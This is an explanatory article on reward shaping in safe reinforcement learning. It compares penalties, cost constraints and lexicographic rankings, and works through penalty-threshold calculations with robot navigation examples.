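# Reward shaping to put safety constraints before goals in reinforcement learning

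## Rewards, penalties, constraints and three meanings of "safety first"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's controller, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called the reward. Reward shaping means changing or adding to that signal to guide learning. A designer who wants a robot to reach its destination without hitting anyone, or a software agent to finish a job without breaking a rule, can try to shape the rewards so that safety takes priority over the goal. The wider field of safe reinforcement learning also includes methods that limit what the optimisation may choose and components that block unsafe actions.

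### A small navigation task

Reinforcement learning problems are usually formalized as Markov decision processes, which Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes as a loop. At each time step the agent observes a state and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward and enters a new state. The reward and next state may be random, but their probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that still matters for the future.

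As an example, a robot moves across a floor of two rows and five columns. It starts at the left end of the bottom row, and its charging dock is at the right end. The middle cell of that row contains a puddle that the robot must stay out of. The state is the cell the robot occupies, and the actions are moves to a neighbouring cell. Reaching the dock gives a reward of +10 and ends the episode, which is one complete run. Every other move gives a reward of 0.

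A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It may fix one action or assign probabilities to several. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, in which each further step multiplies the worth of a reward by the discount factor γ, a number up to 1:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. With γ = 0.9, driving straight through the puddle takes four moves, so the starting cell has a value of 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. Going round the puddle through the upper row takes six moves, which gives the starting cell a value of 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest value, so a successful learner drives through the puddle.

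### Why a goal reward invites violations

The robot takes the short route through the puddle because discounting lowers the value of later rewards and because the reward is the same for the puddle as for ordinary floor. Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to communicate what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. The agent always learns to maximise its reward, so anything the designer cares about but leaves out of the reward has no effect on what it learns. Adding terms carelessly can also cause problems. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

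The omission can be dangerous on physical machines. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (Satija, Amortila and Pineau, 2020) points out that a standard agent has an incentive to explore any behaviour that maximises reward, and that some behaviours damage the agent or its surroundings badly enough to stop the learning. When an agent can get a higher return by breaking a rule, breaking it is the correct solution to the problem as the designer specified it.

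### A price, a limit or a ranking

The simplest remedy is a penalty, a negative reward for breaking the rule. Suppose the designer subtracts *p* whenever the robot enters the puddle. On the short route, the robot enters it on the second move, so that route now returns 7.29 − 0.9*p*. This is 6.39 at *p* = 1, still more than the detour returns, and 5.49 at *p* = 2, which is less. On this floor, the two routes return the same amount when *p* is about 1.54.

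An agent will accept a penalty when doing so gains it more reward than the penalty takes away. In an example from Sutton and Barto, a robot that collects empty cans receives +1 per can and −3 each time its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. These numbers make one rescue cancel out three cans, whether or not the designer thought of it that way. Rewards in current robotics often have several terms of this kind. *VLA-Stem* (2026) describes a safety mechanism for robots driven by vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Its reward is a weighted sum of three terms, for completing the task, avoiding collisions and staying close to the motion that the large model proposes.

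A constraint keeps violations out of the reward altogether and counts them separately. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, treat this as the standard formulation of the field. In a constrained decision process the agent has a reward *r* and a cost *c*, and the task is to

$$\text{maximise}_{\pi}\; J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

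Here π is the policy, *s* and *a* are the state and action at step *t*, and *d* is the limit that the designer sets. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. Suppose entering the puddle has a cost of 1. The expected discounted cost is then 0.9 times the probability of taking the short route, so a limit of 0.09 allows that route in at most 10% of runs. The best policy reaches this limit by choosing a route at random at the start, with a 10% chance of the short one, and has an expected return of 6.04.

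Training on *r* − λ*c* with a fixed λ does not in general enforce the limit, even when λ, the multiplier, is the penalty weight that matches it. Szepesvári (2020) shows why in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, and the puddle example gives the same result. The robot should always take the short route through the puddle if λ is below 1.54, and should never take it if λ is higher. At exactly 1.54 the two routes tie, so every mixture of them is equally good. Going through the puddle every time, which breaks the limit tenfold, then scores as well as going through it in one run in ten, so no fixed multiplier singles out the policy that just meets the limit. One way around this is to use an algorithm that keeps adjusting the multiplier during training.

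The limit applies only to the average cost across runs. Ignoring discounting, an expected cost of 0.1 could mean one puddle entry in 10% of runs or ten entries in 1% of runs. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, object to the standard formulation for this reason, since many applications need a bound on the probability that a single run goes wrong. A stricter version requires the cost to stay under its limit at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues note that such hard constraints are difficult to learn and that engineers often enforce them from outside with a filter, one form of shield, that corrects actions before the machine carries them out.

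In a ranking, or lexicographic ordering, no gain in a lower-ranked reward can make up for a loss in a higher-ranked one. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) defines this in steps. The first step keeps the policies that maximise the first reward, the second keeps those among them that maximise the second reward, and so on down the list. If the first reward is a penalty for each puddle entry, every policy that never enters the puddle passes the first step, including the one that stands still for ever. The second step, which uses the goal reward, then selects the detour.

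When perfect safety is possible, a constraint with a limit of zero selects the same route as the ranking. Suppose instead that the floor is slippery and every path to the dock carries some risk. If the robot cannot even stand still safely, no policy satisfies a limit of zero and the constrained problem has no solution, but the ranking still has a safest option. Skalse and colleagues consider it an advantage that the designer need not know beforehand how much safety is attainable. But if standing still is even slightly safer than moving, the ranking keeps the robot at its starting cell no matter how large the reward at the dock. A tolerance, a margin within which two options count as equally safe, makes the ranking less rigid. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, themselves argue that rankings suit only objectives that nobody would trade off, and that such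 cases may be less common in practice.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Whether limits and rankings add anything to a well-chosen reward depends on whether this is true. It is trivially true in one sense. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, observe that if the goal is one particular deterministic policy, a reward of +1 for the action that policy would take and −1 for any other expresses the goal. But a designer who can write down that reward already has the policy, so there is nothing left to learn.

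Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the exact conditions. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, the sequences of observations and actions that an agent lives through, and over lotteries among histories. They proved that a reward depending only on the latest step can express the goal if and only if the preferences meet five requirements:

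- Completeness: for any two options, the preferences rank one above the other or treat them as equally good.
- Transitivity: the preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never reverses their order.
- Continuity: if one option is better than a second and the second better than a third, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
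- Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories scales the difference between them by a fixed discount for that step.

A limit on expected cost violates independence. Suppose a rule lets the robot use the short route in at most one run out of ten. "Always detour" is then better than "always short", which the rule forbids. But if each policy is used in one run out of ten and "always detour" in the other nine, the order flips. The first mixture is still a pure detour, worth 5.90, while the second is the permitted one-in-ten policy, worth 6.04. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar case with four histories, and another in which continuity also fails.

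A ranking violates only continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues capture it in an axiom that they name Safety First. Let *o*† be a critically unsafe outcome, let *p* and *q* be any two safe prospects, and write ≺ for "is worse than". Then for every probability ε above zero,

$$\varepsilon\, o^{\dagger} + (1-\varepsilon)\, p \;\prec\; q .$$

However attractive *p* is, the smallest chance of disaster makes the gamble worse than *q*. Giving disaster a finite negative reward cannot produce this preference. Suppose disaster has a reward of −1,000, and the choice is between a certain reward of 5.90 and a gamble that yields 7.29 if it goes well. The gamble is still better if the chance of disaster is below about 0.14%. A larger penalty lowers that threshold, but not to zero. Under the axiom, the designer needs two numbers and compares them in order, first the probability of staying safe and then the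 expected reward.

The broken requirements affect what the best policy looks like. Under a limit, it may have to randomise, and it may change with the starting state. Under a ranking, as with a single reward, some deterministic policy is always best from every starting state, as long as the discount factors are below 1.

Researchers disagree about the hypothesis itself. David Silver, Sutton and colleagues hold that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk, and they prefer it as the more general approach. Vamplew and colleagues (2021) dispute this in *Scalar reward is not enough*. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues more narrowly that anyone who accepts the hypothesis can encode only goals whose parts are comparable and exchangeable. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that a single reward may suffice when the environment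 is known and fixed. The puddle is such a case, since any penalty above 1.54 produces the same route as the ranking.

### Three meanings of "safety first"

"Safety first" may mean that safety outweighs the goal in the agent's final policy. Penalties, constraints and rankings all determine how safety is weighed against the goal, but each resolves conflicts between the two differently.

They may instead mean an order of events within an episode, in which the agent checks before it acts. For example, a robot should scan a doorway before driving through it. Safety is then a property of the whole sequence of states. Cloete and colleagues define it this way, using a logical language for statements about time and a score that is non-negative only for sequences that satisfy the rule. A reward that depends only on the robot's current position cannot distinguish a robot that has scanned from one that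 has not. Adding a "scanned" flag to the state solves this, and Bowling and colleagues describe the same kind of repair for another goal that depends on history. However, checking first does not ensure that safety outweighs the goal. A robot could scan the doorway, detect a person and drive on because the reward for crossing exceeds the penalty for a collision.

Finally, "safety first" can refer to the order of training. In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), the agent first learns to estimate the chance of future failure, then adapts its policy to the target task while using that estimate as a precaution. Cloete and colleagues start from a safe base policy and let the task policy make any action at most α times as likely as it was under the base policy. Over an episode of *T* steps, the bound on the probability of a violation grows by at most a factor of α^*T*. With a base bound of 0.1% and α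 = 1.05, the bound is 0.27% after 20 steps and 13% after 100, so the guarantee is useful mainly for short episodes.

Other designers deliberately train safety later. The curriculum in *VLA-Stem* begins in rooms without obstacles, then adds fixed obstacles and then moving ones. The language model *SafeWork-R1* (2025) is trained for general ability first and for safety afterwards, on the grounds that later training on complex tasks tends to erode safety learned early. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) use the same order for smooth and energy-efficient motion in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*. They argue that weighting the reward terms for such motion heavily from the start discourages the exploration needed to learn the task, while a light weight has no effect. Training order affects what an agent discovers and forgets, but which objective wins a conflict depends on the objective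 in force when training ends and on any restriction carried over from earlier phases.

### Safe after training and safe during it

An agent may violate its constraints many times during training before it learns a safe policy. If it learns only from rewards, it discovers a penalty by incurring it, so the robot has to enter the puddle, probably many times, before its value estimates lead it to avoid the puddle. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a road it might kill someone. Skalse and colleagues state that their algorithms learn a safe final policy but do not guarantee safety during training. Kushwaha and colleagues define the field's aim more strictly, as satisfying the constraints "during training and deployment".

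To meet that standard, the agent needs some source of knowledge other than its own mistakes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta et al., 2020) uses an automatic instructor that intervenes before the learner violates a constraint. The instructor doesn't need to know how to do the task itself. Learning safety in an earlier phase can move the violations to a setting where they do no harm, but it doesn't eliminate them. The pre-training in *Learning to be Safe* has to include unsafe actions, because the agent cannot estimate the risk of failure without having seen failures.

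## How large a fixed penalty has to be

On the puddle floor, a penalty of about 1.54 was enough because the short route always led through the puddle. Most hazards are less certain. A robot that cuts through a busy corridor usually doesn't hit anyone, and the rarer collisions are, the larger the penalty has to be to make it avoid the corridor.

### Two routes to the same goal

Suppose a delivery robot receives 10 for reaching its goal and loses 1 for every step, with no discounting. The short route takes 4 steps and runs through the corridor, where the robot hits someone with probability *q*. The detour takes 8 steps and is safe. A collision costs the penalty *p*, and the robot then carries on to its goal. The expected returns are

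$$G_{\text{short}} = 10 - 4 - qp = 6 - qp, \qquad G_{\text{detour}} = 10 - 8 = 2 .$$

The detour has the higher expected return only if *p* exceeds 4/*q*, so the penalty must be above 40 when the risk is 10% and above 400 when it is 1%. At a penalty of 100, the robot avoids the corridor if the risk is 10% but uses it if the risk is 1%, because a 1% chance of losing 100 lowers the expected return by 1, while the detour's four extra steps lower it by 4.

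Suppose building work closes the detour, so that the robot can either use the corridor or stand still until the episode ends after 10 steps. Standing still gives a return of −10. The robot will stand still once 6 − *qp* drops below −10, which at a risk of 10% happens when *p* exceeds 160. This is sensible if a collision would break someone's leg, but not if it would only scuff a shoe. A penalty of 200 works well while the detour is open but stops all deliveries when the detour closes.

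A higher reward for the goal makes freezing less likely. If the goal is worth 100, the robot freezes only when the penalty exceeds 1,060. When the detour is open, the robot still prefers it at any penalty above 40, because both routes end at the goal and the higher reward raises their returns equally. But if the designer wants the robot to wait whenever the corridor is the only way through, a higher reward means the penalty must be larger too.

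If the detour also carries a small risk, say 1%, it is better than the corridor when *p* exceeds 4/0.09, or about 44, but worse than standing still when *p* exceeds 12/0.01, or 1,200. The robot takes the detour only if the penalty lies between these two values. When every route to the goal carries some risk and standing still carries none, a large enough penalty always makes the robot stand still.

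### Dividing the gain by the added risk

The same calculation works for any two policies. If the riskier one earns *g* more from the task and raises the probability of a violation by δ, it loses once *p* exceeds *g*/δ. The penalty threshold for the whole task is the largest such ratio among the policies that are riskier than the best safe one. A designer who cannot calculate that ratio can use a larger number instead:

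$$p > \frac{g_{\max}}{\delta_{\min}} .$$

Here *g*<sub>max</sub> is the largest task gain that any riskier policy could bring, and δ<sub>min</sub> is the smallest increase in violation probability among the riskier policies. A penalty of this size is always enough, but it may be far larger than necessary, because the policy with the largest gain is often not the one with the smallest added risk.

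*The Oversight Game* (2025) proves a bound of this form for an AI agent that can ask a human for guidance and a human who can oversee it. Asking costs *c*<sub>ask</sub> and overseeing costs *c*<sub>over</sub>. A safe policy loses the most if it incurs both costs at every step for ever, which adds up to (*c*<sub>ask</sub> + *c*<sub>over</sub>)/(1 − γ). The proof assumes that every policy that is not safe has a violation probability of at least η. Such a policy loses at least *p*η, so every unsafe policy is worse than every safe one when

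$$p > \frac{c_{\text{ask}} + c_{\text{over}}}{(1-\gamma)\,\eta} .$$

If the two costs add up to 1 and γ is 0.99, the penalty has to exceed 1,000 for η = 0.1 and 10,000 for η = 0.01. Above the threshold, the best policy is the safe one with the lowest oversight cost.

The assumption about η fails if the agent may randomise. A robot that uses the 10% corridor on one trip in a million has a violation probability of one in ten million, and it could make this even smaller. But it also saves its four steps only on those trips, so the ratio of gain to added risk is still 40. In a task with finitely many states and actions, it is therefore enough to compare deterministic policies. There are finitely many of those, so a smallest rise in risk exists among them.

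In continuous tasks, a large enough finite penalty may not exist. Suppose a robot saves 4*v* units of time by driving at speed *v*, and its collision probability is 0.1*v*² at low speeds. The ratio of gain to risk is 40/*v*, which grows without limit as *v* approaches zero. If the collision penalty is *p*, the best speed is 20/*p*, so a larger penalty slows the robot down, but no finite penalty brings the risk to exactly zero.

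Some methods create this situation on purpose by penalising the square of a violation. Suppose a robot gains a reward of 4 for each unit by which it exceeds a limit. A penalty of *p* per unit removes the excess completely once *p* is above 4. A penalty of *p* times the square of the excess leaves an excess of 2/*p*, which is 0.05 at *p* = 40 and never reaches zero. The squared penalty has no kink at the limit, so the objective is easier to optimise with gradients. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) uses a quadratic penalty for agents that explore under constraints, and proves that training brings the expected violation below any chosen margin, rather than to zero.

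### When the failure comes after the mistake

In the examples so far, the penalty comes soon after the decision that caused it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car going too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. The car has not hit anyone yet, but no action can prevent the collision. The mistake was getting into this state, and discounting makes the penalty count for less there than it will on impact.

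*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) derives a penalty threshold for such cases, assuming that each action has a predictable result. The failure set contains the states that the agent must never enter, and the viability kernel contains the states from which the agent can stay out of the failure set forever. The speeding car has left the viability kernel but has not yet reached the failure set.

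An optimal agent never leaves the kernel if leaving is always worse than staying. The proof therefore compares the best possible result of leaving with the worst possible result of staying. Let *T* be the longest time, in steps, for which an agent outside the kernel can put off failure. It earns at most *R* per step until then, and the penalty is still worth at least γ<sup>*T*</sup>*p* after discounting. The value of a state outside the kernel is therefore at most

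$$R\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^{T} p .$$

Inside the kernel, the best safe policy has a value of at least *V*<sub>min</sub> from any state. The step that leaves may also pay better than the step that stays. Write *r*<sub>out</sub> for the highest reward of any step that ends outside the kernel and *r*<sub>in</sub> for the lowest reward of any step that ends inside it. Leaving is worse if *r*<sub>out</sub> plus γ times the bound above is less than *r*<sub>in</sub> + γ*V*<sub>min</sub>. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

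$$p^{*} = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{r_{\text{out}} - r_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right] .$$

With any penalty above *p*\*, every optimal policy is safe and performs the task as well as any safe policy can. The smallest penalty that works may be lower than *p*\*, because the proof assumes the worst case at each point. The threshold grows exponentially with the time to failure because it includes the factor 1/γ<sup>*T*</sup>. At γ = 0.9, every ten additional steps before failure multiply it by about 2.9.

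Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 per unit of time while it falls, then breaks when it hits the ground. No designer would choose this reward deliberately, but a badly chosen stand-in for the real task can have the same effect. With a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2 and a discount that shrinks rewards by a factor of *e* per unit of time, their formula gives a penalty threshold of 4.4 for a fall that takes 1 unit of time, 13.7 for 2 units and 295 for 5.

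A more far-sighted agent usually needs a smaller penalty, but only up to a point. An agent's horizon is the time over which discounting shrinks a reward by a factor of *e*. For the fall of 1 unit, the threshold drops from 59 at a horizon of 0.2 to 4.3 at a horizon of 2, then rises to 5.4 at a horizon of 10. It rises because an agent with a long horizon gives more weight to the losses on its way along the shelf, which make jumping off more attractive.

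The task reward also affects how large the penalty must be. In a second example from Massiani and colleagues, a simplified satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, and the discount factor is 0.6. If the satellite receives a reward of 1 only when it is at its target position with zero speed, any penalty above zero is enough. A more generous reward gives 1 for being near the right height at any speed. Because satellites already bound to fail can also receive this reward, the required penalty rises to 111, although no policy can get more than 2.5 in total. A reward that penalizes high speed and thruster use needs a penalty of at least 136, because it lowers the value of some safe states.

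A designer can reduce the threshold by applying the penalty earlier. If the shelf robot receives the penalty when it crosses the edge instead of when it hits the ground, the threshold for the longest fall drops from 295 to about 2. This requires knowing which states make failure unavoidable. Those states are obvious for the shelf robot, but for a car they depend on the speed, the brakes and the road surface.

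### A bound from the range of rewards

The formula for *p*\* contains quantities that designers seldom know, such as the lowest value of any safe state. Thomas and colleagues give a simpler bound that depends only on the highest and lowest reward per step, the discount factor and the maximum number of steps *H* before an unavoidable failure occurs. In their setting, the agent stays in the failed state forever and receives −*C* at every step, which is equivalent to a single penalty of *C*/(1 − γ) at the moment of failure.

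An unsafe action brings at most *H* steps of the highest reward *r*<sub>max</sub>, followed by −*C* for ever. A safe action brings at least the lowest reward *r*<sub>min</sub> for ever. The safe action is better if

$$\frac{r_{\max}\left(1-\gamma^{H}\right) - C\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma} < \frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma},$$

which rearranges to

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max} .$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound gives these values:

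| Steps until failure | Minimum *C* per step | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,120 |

In the first row, ten steps at the highest reward add up to 9.56 after discounting. A penalty that arrives ten steps later counts for 90.4% of its size, so it must be 9.56/0.904, or about 10.6, to cancel the gain. In the last row, the penalty counts for only 0.66% of its size by the time it arrives, so it must be about 150 times the agent's maximum total reward of 100.

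Thomas and colleagues built the bound into a learning algorithm in 2021 and 2022. The agent learned a model of its movements, used it to predict runs of ten steps, and updated *C* from the highest and lowest rewards observed so far. They tested the algorithm on four simulated robots, which had to run forwards without falling over or, in one case, without touching the ground with their heads. The algorithm earned at least as much reward as four earlier safe learning methods, with a fraction of the violations. When the researchers set *C* by hand, larger values greatly reduced violations during training but slowed learning of the task.

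The proof assumes predictable results, like that of Massiani and colleagues. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random ones, which they did not test. Suppose safe actions carry a risk of at most ε, and dangerous actions lead to failure within *H* steps with probability at least *q* whatever the agent does next. For rewards between 0 and 1, one of their two conditions becomes

$$C > \frac{1-q\gamma^{H}}{q\gamma^{H}-\varepsilon} .$$

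With ε = 1%, *q* = 10%, *H* = 10 and γ = 0.99, *C* has to exceed 11.3, about a hundred times the value needed when failure is certain. The denominator is again a rise in violation probability, and the formula is valid only if that rise is positive. Thomas and colleagues separate dangerous actions from safe ones with a single cut-off and note that *q* cannot exceed it, which rules out a positive denominator. The extension therefore works only for tasks in which dangerous actions are clearly riskier than safe ones.

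*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) also applies the argument to learning from recorded data, where the agent cannot try an action to see how risky it is. It uses the same comparison to set a ceiling on the estimated value of unsafe actions. Training pushes the estimates for unsafe and unfamiliar actions below that ceiling, so that safe actions rank above them.

### Letting the agent estimate the penalty

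Geraud Nangue Tasse and co-authors have looked for a way to set the penalty without knowing the environment in advance. In *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), they define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty for unsafe states that makes the optimal policies safe, regardless of the task rewards. "Safe" here means as unlikely to fail as the environment allows, so the definition also covers tasks where some risk is unavoidable.

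They bound it from above and below with two properties of the environment. The diameter *D* describes how long an episode can take, and the controllability *K* describes how much the agent's choices affect the chance of failure. The upper bound follows from the general rule. Take *D* as the longest expected length of an episode, among policies that eventually end it, and *K* as the smallest difference in failure probability between two deterministic policies that are not equally safe. If the rewards per step run from *R*<sub>min</sub> ≤ 0 to *R*<sub>max</sub> ≥ 0, a riskier policy can gain at most (*R*<sub>max</sub> − *R*<sub>min</sub>)*D* from the task, and it raises the failure probability by at least *K*. This penalty is therefore always enough:

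$$p > \left(R_{\max}-R_{\min}\right)\frac{D}{K} .$$

The definition of *K* has to exclude pairs of equally safe policies, because a difference of zero would make the bound infinite. On the two routes from the start of this section, rewards range from −1 for an ordinary step to 9 for the step that reaches the goal. With *D* = 8 and *K* = 0.1, the bound is 800, twenty times the penalty of 40 that the robot needs. The exact Minmax penalty is much harder to find. Nangue Tasse and colleagues proved that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known method does this efficiently for large environments in general.

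Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues presented a practical version of their method in August 2026, in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*. It tracks the highest and lowest state values the agent has estimated so far and uses the difference between them as the penalty for an unsafe transition. It works with any algorithm that estimates state values and adds no new setting for the designer to tune.

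The earlier experiments by Nangue Tasse and colleagues showed why a designer might want such a method. In a simple chain of states and in a grid with lava, penalties that were too small could leave the agent unsafe, while penalties that were too large could lengthen training. In the lava grid, the agent then learned its own penalty at several levels of noise. When its moves always worked as intended, a fairly small penalty was enough and it took a short route past the lava. When random moves often replaced its own, it learned a larger penalty and took a longer route, but it still failed more often because it started next to the lava and could slip into it on the first move.

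The team also used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal among hazards. Any contact with a hazard ended the episode. The comparison methods were TRPO, a standard algorithm, and two methods for constrained problems with a cost limit of zero. All three earned high returns but often hit hazards. TRPO with the learned penalty hit hazards far less often, but its return was lower. A limit of zero is strict for the constrained methods. Earlier work usually allowed a cost of about 25 per episode, so the result does not show that they are worse at those looser limits.

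The difference between the highest and lowest values is only a rough guide to the necessary penalty. The true values of the delivery robot's states run from about 2 at the start of the detour to 9 just before the goal. A penalty based on them would be about 7, and the robot would still use the corridor at a risk of 10%. Early in training, poor estimates can make the range much wider, so the learned penalty may be larger. But the calculation does not include the collision probability, and with a rare hazard the necessary penalty can be many times the range of values.

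### Why training suffers from a penalty that theory allows

The theorem of Massiani and colleagues sets no upper limit on the penalty. Above the threshold, the optimal policy never incurs the penalty, so the values of states inside the viability kernel no longer depend on its size. Raising the penalty from 400 to 4,000 or 4 million leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This holds for predictable environments where no risk is allowed, since a fixed penalty cannot in general identify the best policy when the risk limit is above zero. It also assumes that the agent has found the optimal policy.

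A learner starts out far from the best policy. Suppose the delivery robot has discovered the detour but still makes random moves that cause a collision on 5% of its trips. Its expected return from the detour is then 2 − 0.05*p*, which falls below the −10 for standing still when *p* exceeds 240. If the corridor has a risk of 1%, the penalty has to be above 400 to keep the finished robot out of it, so no fixed penalty can do this and also keep the learning robot moving. A robot with a penalty of 500 may stop moving before it has learned to take the detour without collisions, although doing so is the best policy at this penalty.

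Rare hazards also make the corridor's value slow to estimate. At a risk of 1%, the robot has a 37% chance of completing its first 100 trips through the corridor without a collision. Before the first collision, the corridor appears to be worth 6 and the detour 2. After that, a few large penalties dominate the robot's estimate for the corridor. With *p* = 600, the detour is better by 2 on average, but the return from the corridor has a standard deviation of about 60. The robot needs roughly 3,600 trips through the corridor to reduce the standard error of its estimate to 1.

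Early collisions can also make an agent too cautious about places where it has never been hurt. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) shows this on a grid where the agent is penalised for entering water and rewarded only for reaching the goal. The agent is a neural network that estimates the value of each action from an image of the grid. It overestimated the risk of every state and gave them all low values, so its policies were conservative and did poorly at the task. A second agent, which was also given its distance from danger, learned to give low values only to the risky states and found the optimal policy. Both agents had the same penalty, so the excessive caution came from how the first agent generalised from its early failures.

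Massiani and colleagues expect such problems. When a neural network approximates the values, changing the estimate for one state also affects others, so the very low values outside the viability kernel can distort those inside it. They leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety in that case. They also warn that a very large penalty can cause poor exploration and make the numerical problem ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors have large effects. They advise choosing the smallest penalty that is large enough, although any larger one is just as good in theory.

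No exact threshold exists when the training algorithm adds a bonus for entropy, as many do. This bonus rewards the agent for keeping its choice of actions varied, and a number called the temperature sets the size of the bonus. The optimal policy then gives every action some probability, including unsafe ones. For example, if the robot chooses between the two routes in a single decision and the corridor risk is 10%, a penalty of 100 gives the corridor an expected return of −4 and the detour 2. The robot still picks the corridor 0.25% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 23% at a temperature of 5.

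Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, proved that no finite penalty removes these choices completely, but that a larger penalty can make them as rare as the designer wants. They also proved that above a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is safe, so a designer can train with the bonus and then have the robot always take its most likely action. The bonus also had an advantage in their grid with a fenced cliff. Agents with a higher temperature kept further from the edge, where fewer safe actions were available. They took longer to reach the target but coped better with random disturbances to their actions.

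*RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) points out that even with a well-chosen penalty, the learned policy is only an approximation and may break the constraint, especially in situations unlike those in training. Its analysis shows that if the penalty is large enough and a safe policy exists, some control inputs close to those of the optimal policy satisfy the constraint exactly and still make progress on the task. The method therefore uses the learned values to guide a separate planner, which checks the constraint explicitly and chooses the robot's movements.

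## Penalties near obstacles and ending the episode on contact

The shelf robot needed a much smaller penalty when it was penalised at the edge than when it was penalised on hitting the ground. Designers can similarly choose whether to penalise an agent for touching an obstacle, coming close to it, or heading towards it too fast. They also have to decide whether a collision ends the episode. Ending the episode usually adds to the penalty, but in some tasks it makes crashing worthwhile.

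### A single charge at contact

A penalty for contact is zero whether the agent is 1 m or 1 mm from an obstacle, so the agent learns nothing about the obstacle before its first collision, and afterwards it learns only where the surface is. If every step gives a negative reward, the best policy takes the shortest path without contact, which grazes the obstacle. If the agent's movement is partly random, the best policy leaves some margin, because passing closer raises the chance of a collision.

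Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, measured this with a simulated robot arm that had to reach past two upright pillars. The arm received its own position and its goal as input, but no information about the pillars. The pillars stayed within 15 mm of fixed positions, so the arm could learn roughly where they were by trial and error. Each step spent inside a pillar reduced the reward by 0.2, but the arm could pass through and the episode continued.

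Arms trained this way passed 9.6 mm from the pillars on average. With pillars of 30 mm radius, as in training, they reached the goal without contact in 92.5% of runs. When Hao made the pillars thicker without retraining the arms, this share fell to 32.9% at a radius of 40 mm and 9.5% at 55 mm.

A larger penalty helped little. At 25 times the original size, the average clearance was 9.9 mm. At 50 times, it was 17.3 mm, and collisions at the training radius fell from 6.5% to 1.0% of runs. But only two of the ten arms trained with this penalty succeeded in at least half of their runs with the thickest pillars. This fits the theory of penalty thresholds, since a penalty large enough to prevent contact gives an arm no reason to stay further away. Giving the arms the pillars' positions and sizes didn't solve the problem either. With the original penalty, these arms still hit the thickest pillars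 in 83.1% of runs.

### A charge that grows as distance shrinks

Hao's alternative adds a penalty for each pillar within 80 mm. At a distance of *d* millimetres from the surface, the arm loses

$$1.5\left(\frac{80-d}{80}\right)^2$$

per step. This is zero at 80 mm, 0.375 at 40 mm and 1.5 at contact, so the arm learns that it is getting too close before it touches anything. Arms trained with this term kept 47.9 mm away on average and succeeded in 89.4% of runs with the thickest pillars. They also stopped colliding at least eight times sooner in training. In return, their paths were about 19% longer, and 5.7% of runs at the training radius ended without reaching the goal.

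Haque, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments*, use a penalty that rises more steeply near contact:

$$r_{\text{dist}} = -\beta \sum_i \frac{\mathbf{1}[d_i < d_{\min}]}{d_i + \epsilon} .$$

Here *d<sub>i</sub>* is the distance from a sampled point on the robot's tool to the nearest obstacle. The indicator **1** equals 1 inside the safety margin *d*<sub>min</sub> and 0 outside it, β scales the penalty, and ε is a small number that keeps the penalty finite at contact. With β = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and a margin of 0.5 m, the penalty for a single point is 0.2 per step just inside the margin, 0.9 at 0.1 m and 10 at contact.

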